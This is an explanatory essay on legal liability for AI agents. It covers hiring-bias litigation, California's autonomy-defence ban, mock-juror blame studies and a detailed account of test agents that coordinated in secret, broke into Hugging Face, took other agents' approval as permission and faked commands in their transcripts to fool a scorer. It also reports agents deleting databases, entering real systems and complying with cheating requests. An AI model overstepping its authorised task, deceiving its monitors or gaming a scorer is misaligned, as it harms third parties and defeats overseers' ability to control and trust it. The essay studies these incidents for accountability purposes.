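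In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed people with similar age-discrimination claims to join the case, and more than 15,000 have done so. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that in June 2026 Lin also let claims under California's employment discrimination law continue, because Workday allegedly designs and operates its tools from that state.

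On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the age-discrimination group and to refuse wider classes that might include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes the company calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026) gives the hearing date as 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday discriminated against anyone or that it was an employer's agent. The 2024 ruling means only that Mobley's allegations would be enough if he proved them.

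Workday's latest filings also show that a claimant needs proof that the tool was used on them, as well as a defendant who can pay. To belong to the group, an applicant must show that the relevant tools "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them, and Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored these people. It adds that two companies built the three disputed features and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. More than 11,500 organisations use its software. Applicants have only a rejection email as evidence when an employer blames the tool or Workday blames the employer's settings.

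### California's ban on the autonomy defence

In October 2025 California's governor approved AB 316, which added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code from the start of 2026. The section applies when a plaintiff claims that an AI system caused harm and sues someone who developed, modified or used it, which includes the deployer. The defendant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

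Defendants can still use their other defences. They can bring evidence that their conduct did not cause the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it. They can also argue comparative fault, meaning that another person or organisation was partly to blame and should bear a share of the damages.

Section 1714.46 takes away a defence, but it does not attribute the AI agent's act to whoever deployed it. Suppose the landlord in the rent example lived in California and sued the council for negligence over his lost records. Leaving aside the special rules for suing public bodies, the council could not argue that the agent had caused the loss by itself. But the landlord would still have to prove that the council had been careless and that this had caused the loss. If the council had tested the agent thoroughly and had no reason to expect the error, he would probably lose, just as he would have before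 the new law. A deeming provision would have made the overwriting the council's own act, and a rule treating the agent as an employee would have made the council pay for the agent's mistake.

California may have abolished a defence that no one could have won with. An AI system cannot be liable, so a company gains nothing by blaming it, and the defendants who succeeded in the cases above did so for other reasons. The California section may matter more against a subtler argument. In negligence law, an independent and unforeseeable act by someone else can break the causal link between a defendant's carelessness and the harm. A deployer might have argued that its AI agent's surprising choice was like such an act, which would be close to the reasoning behind Matthias's responsibility gap.

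The section appears to rule out that comparison but still lets the deployer argue that the harm was unforeseeable. The two arguments may sound much alike in practice, and judges will have to separate them, perhaps in California's own suit against OpenAI. They could sensibly do this by asking what the defendant could have expected when it built or deployed the system, and giving no weight to how independently the system behaved afterwards.

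A defendant arguing comparative fault cannot ask the court to assign, say, 40 per cent of the blame to software and reduce the plaintiff's damages by that amount, because software is not a person. The defendants can still blame each other, and a plaintiff who does not know which of them chose the faulty setting may have to sue them all.

Connecticut has passed a similar rule for employment. Mills reports that since 1 October 2026 employers there have been unable to use AI as a defence to discrimination claims. In a case like Mobley's, a Connecticut employer could not defend itself by blaming the tool it had bought, but the applicant would still have to prove the discrimination.

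## Experiments on how people assign blame and act through AI

In the United States, a jury may decide who pays when an AI agent damages a stranger's computer. The jurors decide who was careless and, in many states, what percentage of the fault each party bears. Software cannot be a party, so if the jurors blame it, someone else's percentage has to change. Statutes that make an official answerable for a computer system also depend on how people behave, because they protect claimants only if the official feels responsible for the system and does something about its mistakes.

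### Mock jurors and the AI system's share of fault

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented lawsuits over generative AI. All of them had at least a bachelor's degree and had passed a short test on what counts as legal fault. Each judged two of four cases, and in every case the victim had lost $100,000:

- A scammer used a fan's fake recordings of a TikTok star to convince her husband that kidnappers had taken her.
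- A man with a kidney condition went into hospital after following an AI diet plan together with a friend's own advice to fast.
- An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduced long passages for strangers.
- A restaurant owner gave an AI system the password to a server he shared with an electronics shop and asked it to fix his slow website. To free up space, it deleted the shop's files without asking.

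The victims sued both the user and the company that built the AI system and offered it to the public. Nguyen and colleagues call that company the deployer, but "AI company" is clearer here because the restaurant owner put the system to work and so is more like the council in the rent example.

The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the AI company, the user and the AI system. The researchers then told them that the system was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

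In the first round, 36 per cent of the jurors gave the AI system some of the fault in at least one case, most often those of the novel and the deleted files, where the AI company's product had contributed to the loss. One juror gave the system 65 per cent of the fault for deleting data "without checking with anyone first" and saw no reason to blame the company separately. Jurors who attributed more of a mind to the AI they used every day were barely more likely to blame the system.

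In the first round, three jurors each assigned 10 per cent of the fault for the leaked novel to the novelist, 40 per cent to the AI company, 35 per cent to the editor and 15 per cent to the AI system. They then dealt with the system's share in different ways.

| Second-round division | Novelist | AI company | Editor | Novelist's total award | Award if the editor has no money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
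| The company takes the whole 15 per cent | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| All three shares grow in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| The novelist and the editor take more than the 15 per cent | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 | $30,000 |

Under these awards, the novelist loses his own percentage of the damages and each defendant pays only its own share. If the editor has no money, the novelist collects $25,000 less under the third juror's division than under the first's, although both jurors began with the same view of the case.

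Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for cases in which part of the AI system's share of the blame ends up with the user or the victim. They found it in 73 per cent of the 97 judgments that had blamed the system. That figure includes jurors who merely scaled up the other shares, which is how American courts usually treat the share of a defendant who cannot pay. Without them, the rate falls to 27 per cent, or about 7 per cent of all the judgments in the study. The lower figure is the fairer measure, but some of those jurors may simply have changed their minds. The study cannot rule this out because no comparison group repeated the task with the AI system still on the list.

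Assigning more blame to the user may be justified. The restaurant owner chose to give an AI system access to a server that held someone else's data, and a council that did the same should expect to be held responsible. Assigning more blame to the victim is harder to justify, because the victim was no more careless when the AI system was removed from the list. Another juror might point this out in a real jury room, but these jurors worked alone and online, read a one-paragraph account of each case, and heard no witnesses.

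### Liability cliffs

A few percentage points can decide whether a victim gets anything, because some American rules have what Nguyen and colleagues call liability cliffs. Under contributory negligence, a victim who is even 1 per cent at fault gets nothing, so all three jurors would have left the novelist with nothing. A milder rule denies damages only to victims who bear at least half the fault. If a juror put the shop owner's fault at 45 per cent and then shifted 5 points from the AI system to him, his award would fall from $55,000 to zero.

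Fault thresholds can also help the victim. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole award from any defendant with some share of the fault. Some states apply this rule only to a defendant with most of the fault, for example 51 per cent or more.

A third round tested whether jurors would adjust their findings to avoid a result they disliked. An on-screen calculator converted their percentages of fault into money. Two-thirds of the jurors worked under a rule with a cliff, a threshold at which the payment changes sharply, and the rest worked under rules without one. Only 10 of the 258 judgments in the first group crossed a cliff. In the second group, 3 of 131 crossed the same thresholds, which those jurors did not know about. One juror lowered a victim's fault from 50 to 49 per cent and called this a "small adjustment". Another raised the AI company's fault from 10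 to 51 per cent by assuming that the company had promised to keep the manuscript safe, although the case included no such promise. None of the jurors who gave reasons for crossing a cliff mentioned the rule. Jurors might be more tempted to adjust their findings with a real injured person in the courtroom.

### Adding the system's share to the deployer's

The law could prevent leakage by adding the AI system's share of the fault to the AI company's. Nguyen and colleagues give two arguments for this without committing to it. The first compares the system to an employee. In *Spencer v Johnson* (2021), a Pennsylvania jury found an employee 19 per cent at fault and the employer 45 per cent. The court added the two, and the total of 64 per cent put the employer over the state's 60 per cent threshold for joint and several liability. If courts treated AI systems the same way, a company could not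 reduce its liability by replacing staff with software. The second compares the system to a product, whose maker can insure against the harm it causes and spread the cost among customers.

For the leaked novel, this would raise the AI company's share from 40 to 55 per cent. Under a 51 per cent threshold, the novelist could then collect his full $90,000 from the company even if the editor had no money.

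American courts would struggle to do this without a new statute. Vicarious liability requires a person who can commit a tort, as the employee in *Spencer* could, and no American state has strict product liability specifically for AI. Real juries also don't record a percentage for the AI system, so a judge would have no share to reassign. A legislature could put the system on the verdict form and tell the judge to add its share to the deployer's, but it would first have to decide whether the deployer is the AI company or the user who put the system to work. California's ban on the autonomy defence binds only defendants, so jurors may still blame the system unprompted.

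Nguyen and colleagues instead propose joint and several liability for everyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI. The victim could then collect the whole award from a careless AI company if the user had no money. The proposal would not help where jurors moved the system's blame to the victim alone, as they did in 24 per cent of the judgments that had blamed the system. Adding the system's share of the blame to the company's would protect those victims too. A careful company would sometimes have to pay, as careful employers already do when their employees are careless.

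### Vague goals and dishonest results

The way people instruct a machine affects how honestly they behave. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) gave Americans a chance to cheat for small sums. Participants privately watched ten rolls of a die and, for each roll, earned the reported number in cents. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them, and instructed it by specifying the number to report for each possible roll, choosing a set of example reports to train it, or setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

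About 95 per cent of people who reported die rolls themselves were honest, compared with about 75 per cent of those who wrote out rules for the machine, 50 per cent of those who chose training examples and 15 per cent of those who used the dial. People could turn the dial towards profit without telling the machine to lie. The researchers counted any setting short of full accuracy as cheating, but the pattern was the same when they compared the reported die rolls.

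The effect was weaker with ordinary written instructions, which is how most people direct AI agents. About a quarter of participants' instructions asked for cheating, and participants did not clearly ask for more cheating from machines than from people. In a second task, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare their income for a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross. Those instructing a machine wanted it to declare 82.9 per cent of their income on average, compared with 85 per cent for those instructing a person.

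Köbis and colleagues report that human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of requests for outright cheating, even though refusing cost them money. The AI models carried out about 95 per cent of such requests in the die task and 60 per cent in the tax task. These models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dated from 2024 or earlier, so newer models may refuse more often. But a department that replaces its caseworkers with AI still loses people who might have objected to an unlawful instruction.

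A rule that held deployers responsible only for what they explicitly told an AI agent to do would reward vague instructions. Suppose a council director tells an agent to reduce spending on rent claims, and the agent starts refusing valid ones. The director can truthfully say that she never asked for this. A court should also ask what a reasonable person would have expected the agent to do with that goal, and whether anyone checked. Under a deeming provision, the law would treat the refusals as the director's own acts, whatever she told the agent.

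Participants could earn at most 60 cents from the ten rolls, so the experiment cannot show how officials would behave with their careers at stake. Köbis and colleagues also point out that instructions to a machine may leave more evidence than instructions to a person, which could discourage some cheating.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people may wrongly hold someone responsible for an automated system that the person could barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography in business, explains that in a moral crumple zone the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology. The *Observer* column *Moral crumple zones* cites the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France plane and the safety driver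 in an Uber self-driving car as examples.

Elish drew the idea from real accidents and the news coverage of them, but an experiment can keep the accident the same and change how much control the operator had. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026), a conference abstract, reports two such experiments with 780 people. Participants judged a case in which a hospital's AI system wrongly assessed how urgently a patient needed care, and the patient died. They held the nurse about equally responsible whether she had to approve each of the system's decisions or only stepped in when necessary. Their rating of her changed sharply only when she had no role once the system was running. In the second experiment, bad design increased the blame for the IT staff and the hospital's board but did not reduce the nurse's. The nurse therefore absorbed blame, as Elish would predict, but did not shield the hospital's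 management from it.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which participants also blamed the human more. A two-member team at a bank had mishandled loan applications, and it was unclear which member was at fault. Participants gave a human team member 7 to 14 points more responsibility, out of 100, when the other member was an AI system than when it was a person. They did this even when they imagined being that team member themselves. The researchers had not registered their predictions in advance, but the result was similar in all four studies.

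Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, found the opposite with British and American participants. In their story, a user told an AI system to make money and it chose to hack into bank accounts. Participants rated the AI system's blame at 74 out of 100 and the user's at 50. When the user had told the system to hack the accounts, the user's rating rose to 87 and the system's fell to 47. Adding a developer who had skipped safety tests reduced the blame on the user who had only asked for money but hardly changed the blame on the AI system.

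The difference may be that nobody knew who had made the mistake at the bank, whereas the AI system had clearly chosen to hack the accounts. Meier, Wylie and Laham likewise found in *Who's to Blame?* that people put more blame on whichever party had broken a norm, human or machine. If so, a log showing what an AI agent chose to do could protect the nearest employee from unfair blame. It could also help a manager who had set a vague goal, because jurors might blame the agent instead.

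Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that people judge a radiologist more harshly for missing something that an AI system had found. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, nearly 75 per cent of mock jurors found that a radiologist had breached the duty of care by missing a brain bleed after an AI system flagged the scan, compared with 53 per cent when the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the AI result. These radiologists could overrule the system, so they bore some responsibility. But if overruling it is legally risky, doctors have a reason to agree with it even when they think it is wrong, which makes their review less useful.

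Results like these may not apply where judges decide such cases, as they normally do in England. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that most of the evidence on doctors comes from lay jurors in the United States, whereas some countries rely on court-appointed experts.

### Responsible people with no real choice

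In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied how responsible people feel for a system they supervise. They had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI system let each participant choose from all six possible actions or from only four, two or one of them. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than the others did, although they had made the best decisions until then. They did not hold the developer any more responsible. Participants with two options felt about as responsible as those with six.

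The participants were not trained drone operators and no real drones crashed, but the assessors in Australia's disability scheme would be in a similar position if they could not change the funding their tool generated. An assessor who only formally made the decision might not feel that it was hers, and might not try to correct it.

Participants with only one option felt less responsible than the rest, even though they could also reject every action, presumably because doing nothing could not save the drone. Similarly, being able to switch off the council's AI agent might do little to make the director of housing feel responsible if she had no caseworkers left to decide the claims.

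## Incident investigations: whether agents' actions can be traced

A court cannot apply any rule of attribution until it knows which AI agent acted, who instructed it and what it had permission to do. Investigators can ask a human employee these questions, but with an AI agent they depend on records, which the deployer usually holds. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The investigators had unusually good records but still left some of these questions unanswered.

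### The evaluation and the attack

OpenAI used ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each ExploitGym exercise, an agent must use one specified software flaw to retrieve a hidden string of data. From 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents with weaker safeguards than its public products have. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

Some of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. Agents that were stuck found ways to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service and to reach the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an outside evaluator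 of AI models, reports that about 1,200 agents used this unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents were trying to learn how OpenAI would score the exercises. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. OpenAI's scorer did not check transcripts for cheating, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

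Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. By OpenAI's account, its monitoring flagged activity inside the company's systems on 19 July, and staff connected the agents to Hugging Face the next day. An outsider would have had trouble making that connection because the agents had used Hugging Face users' login details and had worked partly through an application that an unrelated business was running on Modal, a cloud service. An investigator using Hugging Face's logs would presumably have traced the activity to those users and that business first.

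### What the records showed

Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They worked from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and its written reasoning. To check for gaps, METR picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board.

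This let the investigators identify which agent had found the login details, which had first run commands on Hugging Face's servers and which had coordinated the others. They could also show that agents knew they were exceeding their task. In one passage that OpenAI published, an agent reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and then weighed that against its goal. Courts rarely get such a detailed record when hundreds of people commit a wrong together.

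The agents had tampered with part of that record. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests, and the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people. METR could not rule out falsification too subtle for it to notice. If an agent can edit the log of its own actions, a claimant and a deployer may both have reason to dispute what the log shows.

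The agents' written reasoning was the best evidence of why they acted, but such reasoning may be less useful in future investigations. OpenAI's tests of its later model Astra found a substantial decline in how much the model's reasoning could reveal about potential misbehaviour (Fortune, 2026).

The investigators also had far too much to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so they had AI agents analyse them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack; nearly all the rest of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model. METR describes several mistakes by the analysing agents. One summarised an agent's plainly deceptive attempt to change Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was deceptive. METR did not notice the analysing agents lying, but was not confident that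 it would have caught a lie. An expert witness who relied on their summaries could face difficult questions in court, because the model that wrote them was also used in the attack.

### Who gave the instructions

No human told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The exercises allowed them to use only the specified flaw, and OpenAI describes the result as "dangerous actions that no human directed". The agents' immediate instructions often came from other agents. While it was active, one coordinator sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to that coordinator.

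Some agents treated these messages as permission. OpenAI describes one that paused because running code on Hugging Face's system was outside its task, and resumed when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The analysing agents could make the same mistake. When asked to look again at the deceptive code change, one suggested to METR that the change was less worrying because the other agents on the board had approved it. Agency law would give that approval no weight, because authority has to come from a principal who has it. Neither OpenAI nor any of its agents had authority over Hugging Face's servers.

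The chain of instructions therefore leads back to the people who set up and launched the exercises. The public record contains much less about them than about the agents. On 5 July OpenAI opened a security investigation after the agents' activity caused an outage, and paused some evaluations. METR reports that "OpenAI gave approval" on 7 July to restart them, but neither published account identifies who approved it. OpenAI discloses that in late May one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board and instances of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was. A court deciding whether OpenAI was careless would probably give more weight to that failure of communication than to the agents' messages to each other.

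### What stayed unclear

Security staff rebuilt the shared service after the outage, which erased the earlier message board. METR saw only one transcript from before then. It also could not explain why a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July. It suspects that an external process killed them. If a person at OpenAI had stopped them, what that person knew would matter a great deal, because OpenAI says it discovered the attack more than a week later.

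OpenAI also limited the investigation to dates it chose and to seven questions it agreed with the investigators. The questions did not cover how well the safeguards had worked, how OpenAI had handled the incident, how training had produced the behaviour, or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. A negligence claim would depend heavily on those matters. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigators to look for root causes too, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and that METR accepts this could take weeks or months.

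OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, though METR says that any removal important to the conclusions is noted in the text. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. It admits that, while drafting, it worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in. OpenAI was nevertheless far more open than the department that misled Australia's Ombudsman about Robodebt. It supplied more than a thousand transcripts and twice invited the investigators back to fill gaps they had identified. But the investigators' access depended on OpenAI's invitation, and Hugging Face would have had to sue to compel the same access.

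### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The state alleges violations of the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community or a large number of people share.

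Both claims concern OpenAI's own conduct. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, removed their safeguards, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and assured the public that it kept such tests under strict control. No court has ruled on these allegations. If the state proves them, it does not need a legal rule attributing the agents' acts to OpenAI, and it avoids the problem that software cannot commit a tort. The complaint does refer to "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face", as if attribution were obvious. OpenAI has already made the factual link by acknowledging that the agents were its own.

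The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI can reply that nobody had seen hundreds of agents organise themselves this way, and METR calls the scale and complexity unprecedented. But the state will presumably argue that, as in negligence, only the general kind of harm had to be foreseeable. It is not surprising that agents trained to break into computers, and tested with weakened safeguards, might break into the wrong ones. OpenAI's own account of what its staff saw in May helps the state on this point. California's ban on the autonomy defence may also help, if it applies to a suit by the state.

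The nuisance claim looks harder because it concerns public rights, and the break-in was at a single private company, Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the company's statement that the agents accessed five customer datasets and affected no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. The state argues that OpenAI's tests endanger everyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet, which makes the other incidents important to its case.

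The state and OpenAI also seem to disagree about how the company found out. According to the California Department of Justice, OpenAI claims that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its August report, OpenAI says that it found out from its own alert and then notified Hugging Face. Who noticed first bears directly on whether OpenAI was monitoring its agents properly.

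The state wants restitution, the surrender of any profits from the alleged practices, court orders to stop them, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, about the value of the free computing METR's investigation used. The state may argue for a much higher count, but the court orders would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

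### The dispute over disclosure

California served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state says that OpenAI has since acknowledged losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua also reports an allegation that the company had made only 27 of those incidents public. The state accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications.

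OpenAI denies hiding its failures. In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), it pointed to its technical report, the independent report it had commissioned, its notices to affected organisations and a new framework for disclosing misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what its developers intended. It said that every major AI laboratory had the same problem and that the suit appeared to single it out. The reports on Hugging Face are detailed, but they do not address the complaint about the other incidents, and the public has much less information about those.

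Outsiders exposed one of those incidents. In early September, researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by AI agents on DSEwiki, a German website for software developers that had seen about 20 edits in the previous ten years. They rebuilt deleted pages from the site's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). They could do this because the website kept that history itself and the agents' deletions did not remove it. OpenAI then acknowledged that the agents were its own and that it had not told the public.

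OpenAI said in a statement, reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, that the industry had no clear standard for reporting this sort of misalignment. The claim has some support. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains that the EU code of practice OpenAI has signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that agents filling up a disused website fit neither category cleanly. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune that American transparency laws would not cover these events either. OpenAI later disclosed six more reports of what CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* calls worrying conduct by its models.

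Unless the law requires incidents to be reported, the owner of a damaged computer may never learn whose agent was responsible. A coalition of 15 states has demanded more transparency from OpenAI, and its efforts show how easily basic facts get confused. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes an experimental model that the company "released" in July, but OpenAI says the model that drove the attack was for internal use only.

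### Anthropic's tests

Between late July and early September, Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its own Claude models. Its September 2026 assessment, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, explains that the models entered real organisations' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

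These cases are easier to trace to a human mistake, because somebody set up the connection wrongly and the instructions contained a false statement about where the agents were. OpenAI's agents recognised that they were going beyond their task, whereas Anthropic's had been told, in effect, that their targets were not real. Anthropic did not treat that as a complete excuse, judging that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

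The difference matters little to the organisations whose systems the agents entered, because they had not consented and a mistaken belief about permission does not undo any damage. It matters more in deciding what each company did wrong. A claimant against Anthropic would start with the faulty connection, and a claimant against OpenAI would start with the warnings its staff failed to pass on.

In *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other non-profit groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies together. The groups allege that AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library, entered an Australian government health database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and got round a paywall protecting Georgia's vote counts. Press reports cited in the complaint link the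 last two incidents to Anthropic's models. The groups want court orders rather than damages, so they need not show how much a particular victim lost because of any one company's agent.

### PocketOS and its suppliers

In all these tests the developer was also the deployer, so one company held most of the evidence. Ordinary businesses rarely develop the agents they deploy. For example, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a software company. PocketOS had deployed the agent, but a second company had made the coding tool and a third had developed the model.

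A customer who lost data because of such a deletion could probably seek compensation from PocketOS, with which it had a contract. PocketOS would then have to recover its loss from its suppliers, and the facts it needed would be split among the companies involved. A deployer knows what it asked for and which systems it left open. The toolmaker may have the commands its product sent and the checks it was supposed to make first. Only the model's developer might be able to explain how the model came to make such a choice. Each of the three can plausibly say that another could have prevented the loss by limiting access, asking for confirmation or training the model to be more cautious.

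OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) records that several developers lost files and whole databases to the model after OpenAI had warned of potential risks. The company that made the model can use such a warning to argue that the deployer accepted the danger. That argument should carry much less weight against a third party whose files the agent deleted, because they never accepted the danger.

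### Ways to make agents traceable

None of the main proposals for tracing AI agents passes all three tests of traceable responsibility.

| Proposal | Somebody answers | The action leads to that name | People can explain and correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action logs | No | Only if the log identifies the deployer | Yes, if complete and available |
| Agent identifiers tied to a deployer | No | Yes, if the agent uses its own | No |
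| Registration | Yes, if the law makes the registered person answer | Only alongside identifiers | No |
| Recorded grants of authority | Only if the person granting it must answer | Within the organisation | In part |
| Operational Agency Graph | No | Yes, after an investigation | Explains but does not correct |

The Hugging Face investigation is a strong argument for action logs. Without the transcripts, nobody could have said much more than that a great many agents had been active. The investigation also shows that a log must be stored on a system the agent cannot reach, so that the agent cannot alter it. The log should identify the people who launched the agent and approved its access, because the published accounts of the attack trace the agents minute by minute but leave those people anonymous. Somebody must also read the log. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*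 (Johnson, 2026) describes congressional testimony in which METR and similar groups said that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they are testing.

An agent identifier works like a number plate. The agent attaches it to its emails and requests, and anyone who receives them can look up the deployer. With the council's rent agent, an identifier would let the landlord see at once whose software had connected to his computer. It would have helped Hugging Face little, because the intruders were using other people's login details. A website could refuse all traffic without a valid identifier, but that would also block people who have no reason to carry one.

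Registration would require a deployer to enter its agents in a public register before using them. It is the only proposal in the table that could create a duty to answer, if the law required each entry to name a responsible company or officer, as Britain does for self-driving vehicles. A register limited to commercial products would have missed the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Registering each agent separately also makes little sense when a company starts tens of thousands in a day and they run for less than a week. A register of deployers and the systems they operate would be more practical.

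A recorded grant of authority sets out what an agent may do, who allowed it and for how long. It would help most in a case like PocketOS's, where a dated permission to read the database but not delete it would narrow the dispute to why nothing enforced the limit. The record's main weakness is that it does not enforce the limits it sets out. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents ignored written instructions to use only the specified flaw. A deployer also should not be able to use the record to escape responsibility to a stranger, who never saw the limit or relied on it. The record is better used as evidence of whether the deployer took care. If the council had given its agent permission to change any file on the landlord's computer when the agent needed only to upload a form, the record would help the landlord prove negligence.

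Mukherjee and Chang's Operational Agency Graph is a method for investigators and courts to use after an incident. It maps the causal links between the people, code and AI systems involved. It also assesses whether each system pursued a goal, whether it could predict the consequences, and what safety measures its makers had built in. These features stand in for intention, foresight and care, so that a court can consider a machine's conduct without treating the machine as a person. The graph then helps to divide the blame among the humans and companies behind the systems.

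For the Hugging Face attack, such a map would link the coordinating agents to the agents they directed, and all of them to the researchers who launched the exercises, the team that saw the warning signs in May and the managers who approved the restart. That would be more useful than arguing over whether "the AI" or "OpenAI" did it. It would also show that the agents' approvals of each other added no human authority. But proving the links between people would take evidence from emails, meetings and testimony, which METR's terms did not cover. A court can order a company to produce that evidence once somebody has sued it, but the claimant must first know which company to sue.
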